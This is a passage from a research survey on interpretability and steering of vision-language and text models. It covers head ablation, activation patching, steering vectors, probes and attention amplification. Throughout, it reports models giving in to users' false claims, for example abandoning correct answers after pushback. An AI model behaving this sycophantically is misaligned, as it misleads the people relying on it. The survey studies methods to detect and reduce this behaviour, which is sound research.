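VLMs contain language models, so they may have similar heads for claims about images. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for such heads with a counting task. They chose pictures whose objects a model could count correctly, then asked it to describe more objects than were there. For a picture of three waterlilies, the prompt might be "Describe the four waterlilies in the image". The user assumes a false number but doesn't assert it as a belief. Among the VLM experiments here, this setup is the closest to a user's false claim.

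The researchers ablated selected attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average. They chose the heads whose ablation most often changed the model's answer from the number in the prompt to the true count. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table gives the share of replies with the true count under the false premise, and the accuracy on the neutral question "How many are there?"

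| Model | Heads removed | True count, before | True count, random heads removed | True count, selected heads removed | Neutral question, before and after removing selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 45.7% | 48.5% | 77.8% | 76.9%, 81.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 70.7% | 78.5%, 79.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 30.5% | 34.0% | 70.9% | 80.3%, 79.4% |

Ablation has an advantage over patching here because a head's average output contains no information about the particular picture, so the intervention cannot import the right count from a donor. A general tendency to lower the prompt's number doesn't explain the result well either. The prompts overstated the count by 1 to 5, and subtracting a fixed amount would be right for only one of those offsets. The models must have used the image to find the count in most of the repaired cases, even with the false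 premise in the prompt.

The same heads also affected how the models responded to false claims about colour, such as "Describe the purple banana" with a picture of a yellow one. After Rudman and colleagues removed the heads, the share of replies that gave the correct colour rose from 1% to 79% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 20% to 70% in Qwen2-VL and from 15% to 45% in Janus-Pro. The paper's headline figures are higher because they count replies that mention no colour as successes. These results are evidence that the heads' effect is not limited to the counting test. But when an object is its usual colour, a model can give the correct answer from prior knowledge without using the image, so the counting result is better evidence that removing the heads makes the models rely on the image again.

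LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same underlying language model with different image encoders, and they shared 5 of their 10 most influential heads. The top two were the same in both models, and both were in the first layer. This suggests that the heads are part of how the language model copies from a prompt, which would fit the text-only results. Removing the heads did little harm to performance on three general tests, although Qwen2-VL's accuracy in repeating a sentence on request fell from 100% to 96%.

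### Switching between the image and the model's prior

The VLM experiment built most like neutral-to-misled patching tests a different conflict. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues showed models the blue strawberry and asked both "What color is this strawberry here?", which calls for "blue", and "What color is a strawberry usually?", which calls for "red". For each model, they kept only the pictures for which it gave both expected answers, which left between 73 and 212 of 467.

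They identified influential heads by patching between the two runs, then removed the heads that carried the choice between the two answers. This changed 68% to 96% of the "red" answers to "blue", but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the "blue" answers to "red". The removed heads made up 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads. The paper says that 2.5% to 4.8% of heads mediate the conflict, but that count includes heads that work against the choice, which were not removed.

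The ablation made the model worse at its task, because "red" was the correct answer to the question about strawberries in general. The result shows that the colour in the picture remained available and that the model fell back on it without a few of its heads. It doesn't show that a false claim had been suppressing the colour information. The removed heads may simply help the model act on the word "usually".

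The difference between the two directions also held for a more varied set of odd pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand. Removing the corresponding heads changed 38% to 59% of the prior-based answers and 4% to 14% of the image-based ones, although the results for each model are based on only 17 to 33 pictures.

The experiment also shows why patching one component at a time can understate how much can be repaired. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the full group had 21 heads. Of the answers that changed when Lietzow and colleagues removed all 21, 85.5% did not change when they removed any single head. Thube's 23% comes from patching single components, so patching a well-chosen group might have repaired more.

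### Why patching the last position worked in one study and failed in another

Lietzow and colleagues also patched the whole residual stream at the answer position. The table shows the first layer at which this changed at least half of the answers in each direction, counting any change in the top answer.

| Model | Total layers | Patch from the "here" prompt into the "usually" prompt | Patch from the "usually" prompt into the "here" prompt |
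|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 26 | 13 | 25 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 42 | 31 | 40 |

By contrast, last-position patching almost never worked for Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, partly because they chose layers where the logit lens had only begun to favour the image answer. Lietzow and colleagues tried every layer, including the last ones.

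But depth cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies tested LLaVA-NeXT with the same type of language model. LLaVA-NeXT's average crossover in the logit lens analysis was at layer 12.7. In the experiment by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, patches near that depth left at least 90% of outputs unchanged, while in the other study, a patch from the "here" prompt at layer 12 changed half of the answers.

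The donor probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched a yellow banana's state into a run on a blue one, the image tokens in the receiving run still encoded a blue banana, and later layers could read them. In the strawberry experiment, both runs had the same picture, so the donor state only had to make the later layers read "blue" from the image tokens, without carrying the colour itself.

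The success rate also depends on the direction of the patch. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues pushed the model towards its prior, which was also the harder direction in the strawberry experiment. In LLaVA-NeXT, a patch from the "usually" prompt had to be applied at layer 31, the last one, to change half of the answers. After earlier patches, the remaining layers could apparently still recover the colour from the image.

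A patch against a false user claim would resemble the strawberry experiment, since both runs would use the same image. But a question about strawberries in general doesn't assert that the pictured strawberry is red, so the later layers in that experiment had no false claim to process.

### Are the failures repairable in principle?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues flipped most answers with patches at every position, including 79% to 94% of those that had originally followed the image. But the donor image showed a yellow banana, so these patches could only remove the original image's influence, not restore it.

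Their argument that models could be repaired rests on a separate comparison between pictures on which a model favoured the visible colour (successes) and those on which it favoured the expected one (failures). They measured the distance between a model's activations for the recoloured picture and the original, at a layer before the logit lens crossover. If poor perception caused the failures, this distance should be smaller for failures than for successes. The difference was not statistically significant in six of ten models, and in three others the distance was larger for failures. Only LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters fitted the perception account, with a distance 20% larger for successes.

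Linear probes gave a similar result. In early layers, their average confidence in the visible colour differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures. Across 3,451 model-picture pairs, the distance between activations predicted success with a score of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the models encoded the image content about equally well whether or not they used it.

This evidence is limited, though. Some models failed on so few pictures, only 22 for LLaVA-OneVision, that the test could easily have missed a real difference. The distance also captures any change in the activations, including changes unrelated to colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. They also found a correlation of 0.847 between a model's success rate and the gap between the two answers' logits in the final layer.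 A strong correlation was to be expected, because they defined success by which of those logits was higher.

In a behavioural study, *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that perception does differ between successes and failures. They had VLMs fill a gap in a caption such as "Some women are playing ___ on the beach". The wording suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The conflict is again with the model's prior, here one evoked by the caption. The researchers compared cases where the image corrected the model's text-only guess with cases where the model kept the wrong guess.

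The models then answered direct questions about each picture. When the wrong guess had persisted, accuracy was on average 9.8 percentage points lower on questions such as "Is soccer being played in the image?" and 10.7 points lower on who was playing what. The gap was 33.7 points on questions that tested whether the model would reject a false description, such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" Even in the failures, three of the four models correctly answered at least 83% of the questions about the soccer game itself. In most failures, then, the model could still recognize what the picture showed, though somewhat less fully or less reliably than when it answered correctly.

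A model's activations can distinguish two pictures as well in its failures as in its successes, even when the model is less able to answer questions about the failures. A neutral run may therefore not contain a correct answer to patch in. Patching studies usually avoid this problem by choosing questions in advance. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion. Their success rate applies only to answers that the user's opinion demonstrably changed, and the rate for all wrong answers given to misleading users would be lower.

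## Can a model be steered towards the image or away from agreement?

Patching repairs one answer at a time and needs a separate neutral run for each question. Steering avoids these separate runs because researchers compute a vector once, from many examples, and add it to the model's activations whenever it answers a new question.

### How to build a direction

The usual method starts from two sets of inputs that differ in one respect. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the activations at some layer $\ell$, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

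$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_{i,\ell} - b_{i,\ell}\right)$$

Here $a_{i,\ell}$ and $b_{i,\ell}$ are the activations for the two members of pair $i$. In later runs, the researchers replace the activation $h_\ell$ at chosen positions with

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha d_\ell$$

The strength $\alpha$ controls the size of the push, and a negative value reverses it.

*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) applies this method to text-only models. It uses 100 questions in which the user states a false belief, each with one reply that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. The direction is the difference between the average layer-20 activations for the two kinds of reply. The paper scales this direction to length one, multiplies it by $\alpha$, and adds it to the activations in layers 19 to 21, at the last prompt token and every generated token. A positive $\alpha$ should make the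 model more sycophantic, and a negative one less.

Steering is closely related to patching. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the activations at the answer position in the neutral and misled runs for question $i$. A patch adds $a_i - b_i$ to the misled run's activation, while steering with $\alpha = 1$ adds the average of these differences over many questions. Averaging keeps what the questions have in common and mostly cancels what is specific to one picture. A direction computed from hundreds of objects in different colours therefore can't carry "yellow" over from the neutral run, as a late patch can. If a steered model says "yellow", the colour has to come from the steered run itself, through either the photograph or the model's prior. The direction can still carry a tendency that the examples share, such as rejecting whatever the user proposes.

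Researchers can also use the weights of a linear probe, one for each dimension of the activation, as a direction. Another option is to train a vector, adjusting it until it changes the model's answers as intended. These methods can give different directions even on the same examples, because the probe is fitted to separate the sets of examples as reliably as possible, while the vector is trained to change the output.

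### The contrast gives a direction its meaning

The direction $d$ captures every consistent difference between the two sets, including ones the researchers didn't intend, so the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that it represents "truth" or "sycophancy".

| First set | Set subtracted from it | Intended effect | What else the direction may carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to answer from the image | Instructions to answer from the text | Follow the image | Obedience to this kind of instruction |
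| Pictures of recoloured objects | The original pictures | Report the visible colour | A sign that something looks odd, or traces of the editing |
| True statements | False statements | Favour the truth | Whether a statement contains "not" |
| Replies that hold firm | Replies that give in | Resist pressure | The absence of phrases like "my apologies" |
| Neutral prompts | Prompts with a false claim | Ignore the claim | The length and layout of the prompt |

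*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these contrasts in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, using only text questions although the model can take images. A "truthful" direction from earlier work came from questions about factual accuracy. The paper's own "sycophancy" direction came from dialogues in which a model either gave in or held firm after the user wrote "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

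Steering along the truthful direction made the model's answers more accurate both before and after the pushback, but it did little to stop the model abandoning correct answers. Steering against the sycophancy direction did reduce those reversals. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged −0.22 over attention heads, whereas it would be −1 if holding firm and being truthful were the same thing inside the model. A vector that improves a model's general knowledge of an object may therefore not help it resist a user's false claim about the one in the image.

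### Steering with an instruction to use the image

*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between an image and a false text passage, with no user claiming to believe the passage. Each of its 2,000 questions offered one answer supported by the image and one supported by the passage. Every model tested scored above 95% when given only one source, so most errors under conflict were not caused by failure to perceive the image. Yet the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 followed the image in only 13.4% of the cases where it consistently followed one source.

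To build a direction, the researchers put each question to a model twice, telling it once to answer from the image and once to answer from the text. They averaged the difference in activations at the last token. In Qwen2.5-VL, this difference was largest and most consistent in layers 20 to 23, and they used this to choose the layer for steering. They then scaled the direction to the average length of the model's own activations and added it at every token. This is a large change, and too large a weight made the output repetitive and meaningless.

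Steering with the vector raised the share of image answers from 15.3% to 48.1% in Qwen2-VL and from 37.5% to 57.1% in LLaVA-OneVision. With a written instruction to rely on the image, the shares were 32.3% and 52.8%. The vector therefore had a larger effect than the sort of instruction it was derived from, although the margin was modest in LLaVA-OneVision. Steering towards the text raised Qwen2.5-VL's share of text answers from 35.4% to 63.6%.

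The benefit was much smaller on PhD, a separate benchmark that puts misleading text beside an image. Steering raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 6.0% to 18.4%. Most of the gain came from questions about which objects were present, where accuracy rose from 8.0% to 51.5%. On questions about attributes, the category closest to the banana's colour, accuracy stayed at 10.0%, and on counting it fell from 6.0% to 5.0%. LLaVA-OneVision improved more evenly, from 6.4% to 17.7% overall, but it reached 16.2% with four worked examples in the prompt and no change to its activations.

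### A changed preference is not robustness

Steering a model towards the image helps when the image is right. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested this kind of steering when both the image and the text were wrong. They asked Qwen2.5-VL factual questions that it could answer from memory, then gave it two passages with different false answers, one as text and one as a picture of text. The test included no photographs or user claims.

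The model tended to follow whichever came second, the text or the picture. Among the questions on which it consistently followed one of them, it chose the picture 89% of the time when the text came first, and the text 69% of the time when the picture came first. Lee and colleagues then steered it towards text, using a separate direction for each order. At the highest strength, it chose the picture 80% of the time when the text came first, and the text 93% of the time when the picture came first. At the lowest strength, both percentages rose slightly from their unsteered levels.

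A robust model would give the same answer in either order. Here the right answer was in neither passage, so steering along an image–text axis could not produce it. Fine-tuning the model on examples of conflict worked somewhat better, reducing the imbalance in both orders, though by very little when the image came first. In a system that steers towards the image, someone still has to decide when the image should take priority. If the model misread a blurred photograph, steering would make it harder for the user to correct the mistake.

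### A learned switch between image and prior

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, trained a steering vector instead of computing one by averaging. Their images conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, for example by showing the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They asked each question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it, and counted a picture as a success only if the model followed both instructions. They scored each answer by checking which of the two candidates the model assigned a higher probability.

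Six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families succeeded on 14.7% of pictures on average. This is below the 25% expected from random guessing, because a model that ignores the instruction prefers the same answer both times and always fails. After fine-tuning on one type of question, the average across all types rose to 52.7%.

The original models followed both instructions too rarely, so Li and colleagues used the fine-tuned models to find where the choice happens. They patched attention outputs at the answer position from runs with one instruction into runs with the other. In each model, the choice depended on a band of up to 12 neighbouring layers in the middle to upper part of the network.

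At the last of these layers they trained a vector $u$ of length one. They adjusted it until copying only the activation's component along $u$ from one run to the other also transferred the other run's answer. They could then drop the instruction and set that component to a constant:

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

Steering sets the activation's component along $u$ to $c$ and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. The model follows the image at one value of $c$ and its prior at another.

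Applying this switch to the original models raised the success rate from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random vector reached only 5.9%. The 5.9% shows that a random vector works poorly as a switch, but it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that a random vector disrupts the model. Without an instruction, the two prompts are identical, so a vector that had no effect would score zero.

For a misled user, only the half of the test that asks the model to follow the image matters. The original models did so on 45.7% of pictures when told to. With the switch set to the prior, they gave the expected answer on 77.6% of pictures and failed on the other 22.4%. They passed both halves on 37.7%, so with the switch set to the image they can have followed it on at most 37.7% plus 22.4%, or about 60%.

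The same study also put each odd fact into a sentence. When told to rely on the evidence, the models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7% of the time. They were about equally good at ignoring either one. A false sentence may therefore influence a model more than a photograph does, even when no one presents it as a belief.

The researchers also checked whether the neglected information was present in the models. They trained an image generator on ordinary photographs to redraw pictures from the final-layer image tokens, then tested it on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. For three models that had answered almost none of the questions about such pictures correctly, 93.4% to 97.8% of the redrawn animals kept the incorrect leg count. Each layer's image tokens come from those of the layer before, so the leg count must also have been present in earlier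 layers, where attention heads could have retrieved it. However, the generator includes its own trained six-layer network, which may extract information that the models' heads cannot.

### Steering with pictures and with sparse autoencoders

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed their steering direction by subtracting the average activations for 200 original pictures from those for recoloured versions, then added it at every position. Here too, the image conflicted with the model's prior.

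They compared this with steering through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction and ideally stands for one recognizable thing. They selected 50 features that were more active for recoloured pictures and 50 that were more active for the originals, then strengthened the first group and weakened the second. An autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly, so they converted the features back into an activation before and after the change and added only the difference to the model's own activation.

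The table shows the results on 293 other recoloured pictures, at the best layer for each method.

| Model | Accuracy before | Averaged direction (layer) | Fixed, broken | Sparse autoencoder (layer) | Fixed, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 87.4% (12) | 6, 2 | 88.1% (4) | 6, 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% (3) | 16, 6 | 87.4% (3) | 14, 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 91.8% (6) | 11, 1 | 90.4% (3) | 8, 2 |

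The gains of 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points look small partly because the models were usually right without steering. Steering fixed between 15% and 33% of their errors. But it changed few answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In a simple sign test on those changes, three of the six results would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, before correcting for the choice of the best of five layers, which was apparently made on the same pictures.

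Steering worked best at early layers. In InternVL2, the averaged direction gained 3.4 points at layer 3, 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, nothing at layer 19 and 0.3 at layer 26. The researchers infer that steering has to act before the model starts to resolve the conflict. But their vector also changes the image tokens, so at layer 3 it may simply make the unusual colour easier to recognise. In that case it would be improving perception, although their paper attributes the errors to what happens after perception. Every test picture was recoloured, so a vector that only encodes "this object has an unusual colour" would also have helped on all of them.

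Steering only the last token had no effect. Zhang and colleagues found their strongest signal at that token, in much later layers, but they were looking for the effect of an instruction, which has to reach the answer position to have any effect. Differences between two pictures begin in the image tokens. The two kinds of direction act on different stages of the computation, so no single layer is best for steering towards the image.

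### Directions for agreement in tests without images

A direction for agreement is more relevant to the problem of a misleading user than a direction for the image, but nearly all the evidence on it comes from text-only questions. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced deference in all 30 combinations of model and prompt tested. In one, Llama-3.1-8B's deference rate fell from 76.5% to 24.3%. But *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failed search for such a direction.

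Genadi and colleagues show that the effect of steering depends heavily on which model component is steered. They trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it kept its answer, then used the probes' weights to steer the model. The table gives the share of correct first answers that the models abandoned after pushback, on questions designed to catch common misconceptions.

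| Intervention | Gemma-3, 4B | Llama-3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

In Llama, a random direction accounted for about a third of the best result, so the fair comparison is between 42.7% and 25.0%. Steering the residual stream did no better than a random direction in the heads, even though a probe on Gemma's residual stream had reached 99.6% accuracy. Wording probably contributed to that accuracy, because the paired dialogues differ only in the model's last reply, and a probe could detect an apology there without finding what caused the model to give in. Steering also helped less on other question sets. Gemma's rate fell from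 52.0% to 44.4% on one and from 52.4% to 51.5% on another.

A better-designed contrast may produce a cleaner direction. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) replaced pairs of replies with a graded series. They had a model rewrite each reply three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so, which gave seven levels. Of the 65,536 features in a sparse autoencoder, they kept only those whose average activity rose steadily from level to level. This should filter out accidental differences between replies, which are unlikely to grow in step with sycophancy across a whole series.

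Setting the selected features to zero in Llama-3.1-8B gave a sycophancy score of 0.33, where lower is better. The most effective written instruction also scored 0.33, and steering with a direction computed in the usual way scored 0.43. The new method's advantage over ordinary steering is uncertain because each average comes from only 50 test scenarios, with a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, and other versions of the method scored as high as 0.48.

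The score measures whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids being direct or accepts the user's framing, which is different from giving up a correct answer. Some of the selected features responded to "formal honorific salutations" and to grand claims of authority in role play. Removing them may well reduce flattery, but there is no particular reason to expect it to restore a correct answer about the colour of a banana. *Beacon* (2025) reports a related limit. Steering mostly removed emotional agreement, and the remaining errors were increasingly hedged replies that avoided conflict.

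A direction that reduces sycophantic agreement may also reduce agreement with correct statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction computed from averages had this effect on a model. The model's activations distinguished warranted agreement from sycophantic agreement, but the direction overlapped equally with both. The paper leaves open whether trained directions or sparse-autoencoder features would be more selective.

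### The test on video models

Few researchers have tested an agreement direction on questions about images or video. The most direct test is in *Flattery in Motion* (Zhou, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which studied models answering multiple-choice questions about video under misleading pressure from users. In most of its seven scenarios, after the model answered, the user objected, expressed doubt, rejected the right option or endorsed a wrong one. In another, the misleading cue came with the question.

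The researchers subtracted the average activation for neutral prompts from the average for matched prompts with pressure. They then steered the model away from this difference at one layer. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, averaged over the seven scenarios, and accuracy on neutral questions.

| Model | Misled, before | Misled, after steering | Neutral accuracy, before and after |
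|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.9% | 19.5% | 72.1%, 70.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 30.3% | 6.3% | 73.8%, 72.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.1% | 3.2% | not given |

These effects are large under the kind of conflict most relevant here. Other remedies helped Qwen2.5-VL less. A majority vote over three answers left its average at 44.7%, a prompt to check the answer against the video raised it to 52.8%, and restricting the model to three relevant frames lowered it to 30.4%. When the user rejected an answer in the strongest terms, however, the model lost fewer answers with the three-frame restriction (17.9%) than with steering (32.5%).

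The starting rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since Zhou and colleagues selected videos on which Qwen2.5-VL was easily misled. A more serious doubt is that the steered models may have copied their own first answers, which the follow-up prompts include. A model that did this would never be misled, whether or not it used the video again. LLaVA-OneVision's rate fell to exactly 0.00% in five of the seven scenarios, as copying would produce, and it is also the model that was not checked on neutral questions.

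Measuring how often steered models accept valid corrections would help show whether they copy their first answer or check the video again. Without steering, the three models corrected between 15% and 20% of their initial errors after the user's follow-up. A model that always repeated its first answer would correct none, while one that checked the video again should still correct some. The neutral questions can't test this because they contain no first answer to copy.

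### What the limits of truth directions imply for images

A direction that represents whether a statement matches the picture would be more attractive than one towards images or away from agreement. Research on text-only models suggests that such a direction would be hard to find. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", at every layer of four models. They scored each probe on other kinds of statement, with 0.5 again meaning chance.

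In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements was almost perfect from layer 4. But on sentences with "not", the same probe scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, getting nearly every label backwards, because what it had learned depended on the form of the sentence. A single direction worked for both forms only in the middle layers. This may be a problem for visual steering, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found most effective at layers 3 to 12. A direction from such early layers might lower the score of "the banana is brown" but raise the score of "the banana isn't yellow", though both are false.

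The truth direction also changed with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one in some layers. A user's claim, such as "I think it's brown", also changes the prompt, so a direction computed from neutral questions about images could lose its effect in the misled runs it is meant to repair.

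Harder tasks needed their own directions. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities lie in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Truth directions for arithmetic appeared in later layers than those for simple facts. Steering results on images are similarly uneven. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, fine-tuning on one kind of question carried over well to colour but poorly to counting and weight. A direction that restores image-consistent answers about a banana's colour may not restore them for the number of bananas or their position on the plate.

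Statements about images pose a further difficulty because the same sentence, such as "The banana is yellow", can be true of one picture and false of another. A direction for visual truth therefore has to represent a relation between the sentence and the image. Researchers could isolate it by pairing every sentence with one picture that it matches and one that it doesn't, and every picture with one true and one false sentence. Subtracting the average activations for mismatched pairs from those for matched pairs would then cancel the wording and the image content, and leave the match. A probe for whether a chest X-ray fits its report, such as the one by Eldagla and colleagues, gives a weak direction of roughly this kind. To be useful against a misleading user, the direction would also have to work on negated claims and on prompts that already contain the user's false belief.

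## Does amplifying visual features or visual attention restore the answer?

Researchers can strengthen visual information that the misled run already contains, rather than bring in activations or vectors from other runs. They turned to this partly because misleading text tends to draw attention away from the image tokens. They can edit the picture, raise attention to the image tokens, scale the output of heads that carry visual information, or mix an intermediate layer's prediction into the final one. The later in the model they intervene, the further the correct answer must already have spread from the image tokens. If the banana's colour never left those tokens, raising attention to them may help, but there is no intermediate prediction of "yellow" to mix in.

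### Sharpening, enlarging and restoring the object

Vankadaru and DuTell tried the simplest option, editing the picture. Their images contradicted the model's prior, as with the pirate's eagle, and their prompts contained no false claims. They outlined the unexpected object and sharpened it or raised its contrast. They predicted that this would produce more image answers, but the prediction failed in all nine models they tested. Across six levels of sharpening and contrast, the change in the share of image answers ranged from −4.5 to +0.8 percentage points. Enlarging the object to 1.5 times its size did not raise the margin in any of three LLaVA-type models, and cropping the picture to the object lowered the share of image answers in eight of nine models.

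Restoring lost detail did help when the whole picture was heavily blurred. Bringing back the object alone raised the share of image answers by 10 to 35 points in all nine models, while restoring an equal area elsewhere changed little. A clear picture apparently already supplies the detail these models can use, so sharpening a clear photograph of a banana probably wouldn't help a misled model either. Restoring a blurred photograph might help, but it would do so by improving what the model sees rather than by undoing the effect of the claim.

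### Raising attention to the image tokens

An attention head gives each earlier position $i$ a score $s_i$, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted sum of vectors $v_i$ computed from those positions:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Raising the scores of the image tokens increases their share of the output and reduces the share of the text, including the user's claim. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, did this for each image token with

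$$s'_i = s_i + \lambda\,|s_i|$$

and left the scores of the text tokens alone. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the value they used for LLaVA-1.5, a score of 2 becomes 3.8 and a score of −2 becomes −0.2.

The formula also changes how a head divides its attention within the image. Scores of −4 and −1 become −0.4 and −0.1, so the head gives the two tokens almost equal attention. For InstructBLIP the researchers used $\lambda = 1.1$, which turns the same scores into 0.4 and 0.1 and reverses their order.

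Amplifying visual attention can restore the answer only if the image tokens contain it in a form the attention heads can use. A claim that follows the image can't have changed what those tokens contain, but they may never have contained the answer in a usable form.

Unlike most experiments on VLM internals, this one tested false claims from a user. It used the 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images in MM-SY, a benchmark introduced in the 2024 version of the paper. After the model answers correctly, the user asks it to choose a particular wrong option, in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone. LLaVA-1.5 gave in 94.6% of the time. Training the model to resist reduced this to as little as 5.4%, and the trained versions gave more attention to the image tokens from about layer 15 onward. This suggested raising that attention directly, without training.

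The last two columns of the results table cover questions that the model first got wrong. In one test the user then supplied the right answer, and in the other the user gave only a hint.

| Model | Layers amplified | First answer correct | Gave in to false claim | Accepted right answer | Corrected itself after hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1–32 | 23.3% | 39.7% | 15.4% | not given |
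| LLaVA-1.5 | 1–16 | 26.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% | not given |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16–32 | 88.3% | 64.4% | 67.0% | 10.3% |
| InstructBLIP | none | 78.0% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 2.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 16–32 | 69.7% | 59.6% | 62.0% | 15.2% |
| BLIP-2 | none | 71.9% | 38.3% | 25.6% | 11.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 16–32 | 71.5% | 34.3% | 24.5% | 2.8% |

Amplifying attention in the lower layers reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's first answers to about 25%, which is chance with four options, so its lower rates of giving in to false claims don't show resistance. Amplifying only layers 16 to 32 preserved its accuracy and reduced giving in by 30.2 points. Vankadaru and DuTell found that image evidence moves to the answer position at a depth within this range in the same model.

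Accepted corrections also fell by 31.6 points. LLaVA-1.5 had become less responsive to users by about the same amount whether they were right or wrong. A hint without an answer is a better test of whether a model uses the image again, because the model has no proposed answer to copy. In this test, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP corrected more of their errors, but BLIP-2 corrected fewer.

### Directing attention to one object

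A VLM might benefit more from extra attention to the relevant object than to the whole image. Vankadaru and DuTell redirected the attention of 20 selected heads to the unexpected object in three LLaVA-type models. This raised the margin by 0.82 to 1.45 logits, while redirecting attention to a random region of the same size changed it by −0.08 to +0.15. But on questions about which of two objects was larger, redirecting attention to the unexpected object lowered the margin by 0.28 to 0.93 logits. The answer to such a question also depends on the other object, which received less attention.

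The benefit did not carry over to natural photographs. The researchers paired each yes/no question with two photographs, one for which the answer was yes and one for which it was no, so a model's default answer, the one it gave without any image, was right for one photograph and wrong for the other. Accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower when the photograph contradicted the default answer. Steering attention left accuracy on those photographs essentially unchanged.

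The researchers also injected a direction derived from the model's default answer, the one it gave from text alone. On photographs that contradicted the default, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in LLaVA-NeXT, 13.6 in LLaVA-1.5 and 13.5 in BakLLaVA. On photographs that agreed with the default, accuracy fell by 2.9, 11.8 and 10.6 points, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Pushing the models away from the default would produce this pattern even if they became no better at using the photograph. The default was also mostly a habit of answering yes or no, which is a different source of error from a user's false claim or knowledge about objects such as bananas.

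### Weakening the claim as well

Another option is to reduce attention to the false claim itself. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) combined this with increased attention to evidence. Some of the models tested accept images, but the tests contained none, and the "evidence" was a text passage or note in the prompt.

Their method, SPAE, calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model quotes the parts of the prompt that express user pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. In the second call, it answers the original prompt while the method changes its attention to the quoted tokens. If the claim's tokens together receive a share $S$ of a head's attention, each of their weights becomes

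$$a'_k = \frac{\alpha\,a_k}{1-(1-\alpha)S}$$

The same denominator rescales the other weights so that all the weights still add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a claim that had received 40% of the attention receives about 17%. The method then raises the evidence's share by 50 percentage points, capped at 70%. Unlike the MM-SY formula, the method preserves the relative weights of the tokens within the claim and within the evidence. Some of the models also have layers that store a running summary of the text instead of computing attention weights. In those layers, the method adjusts how strongly each token is written into the summary.

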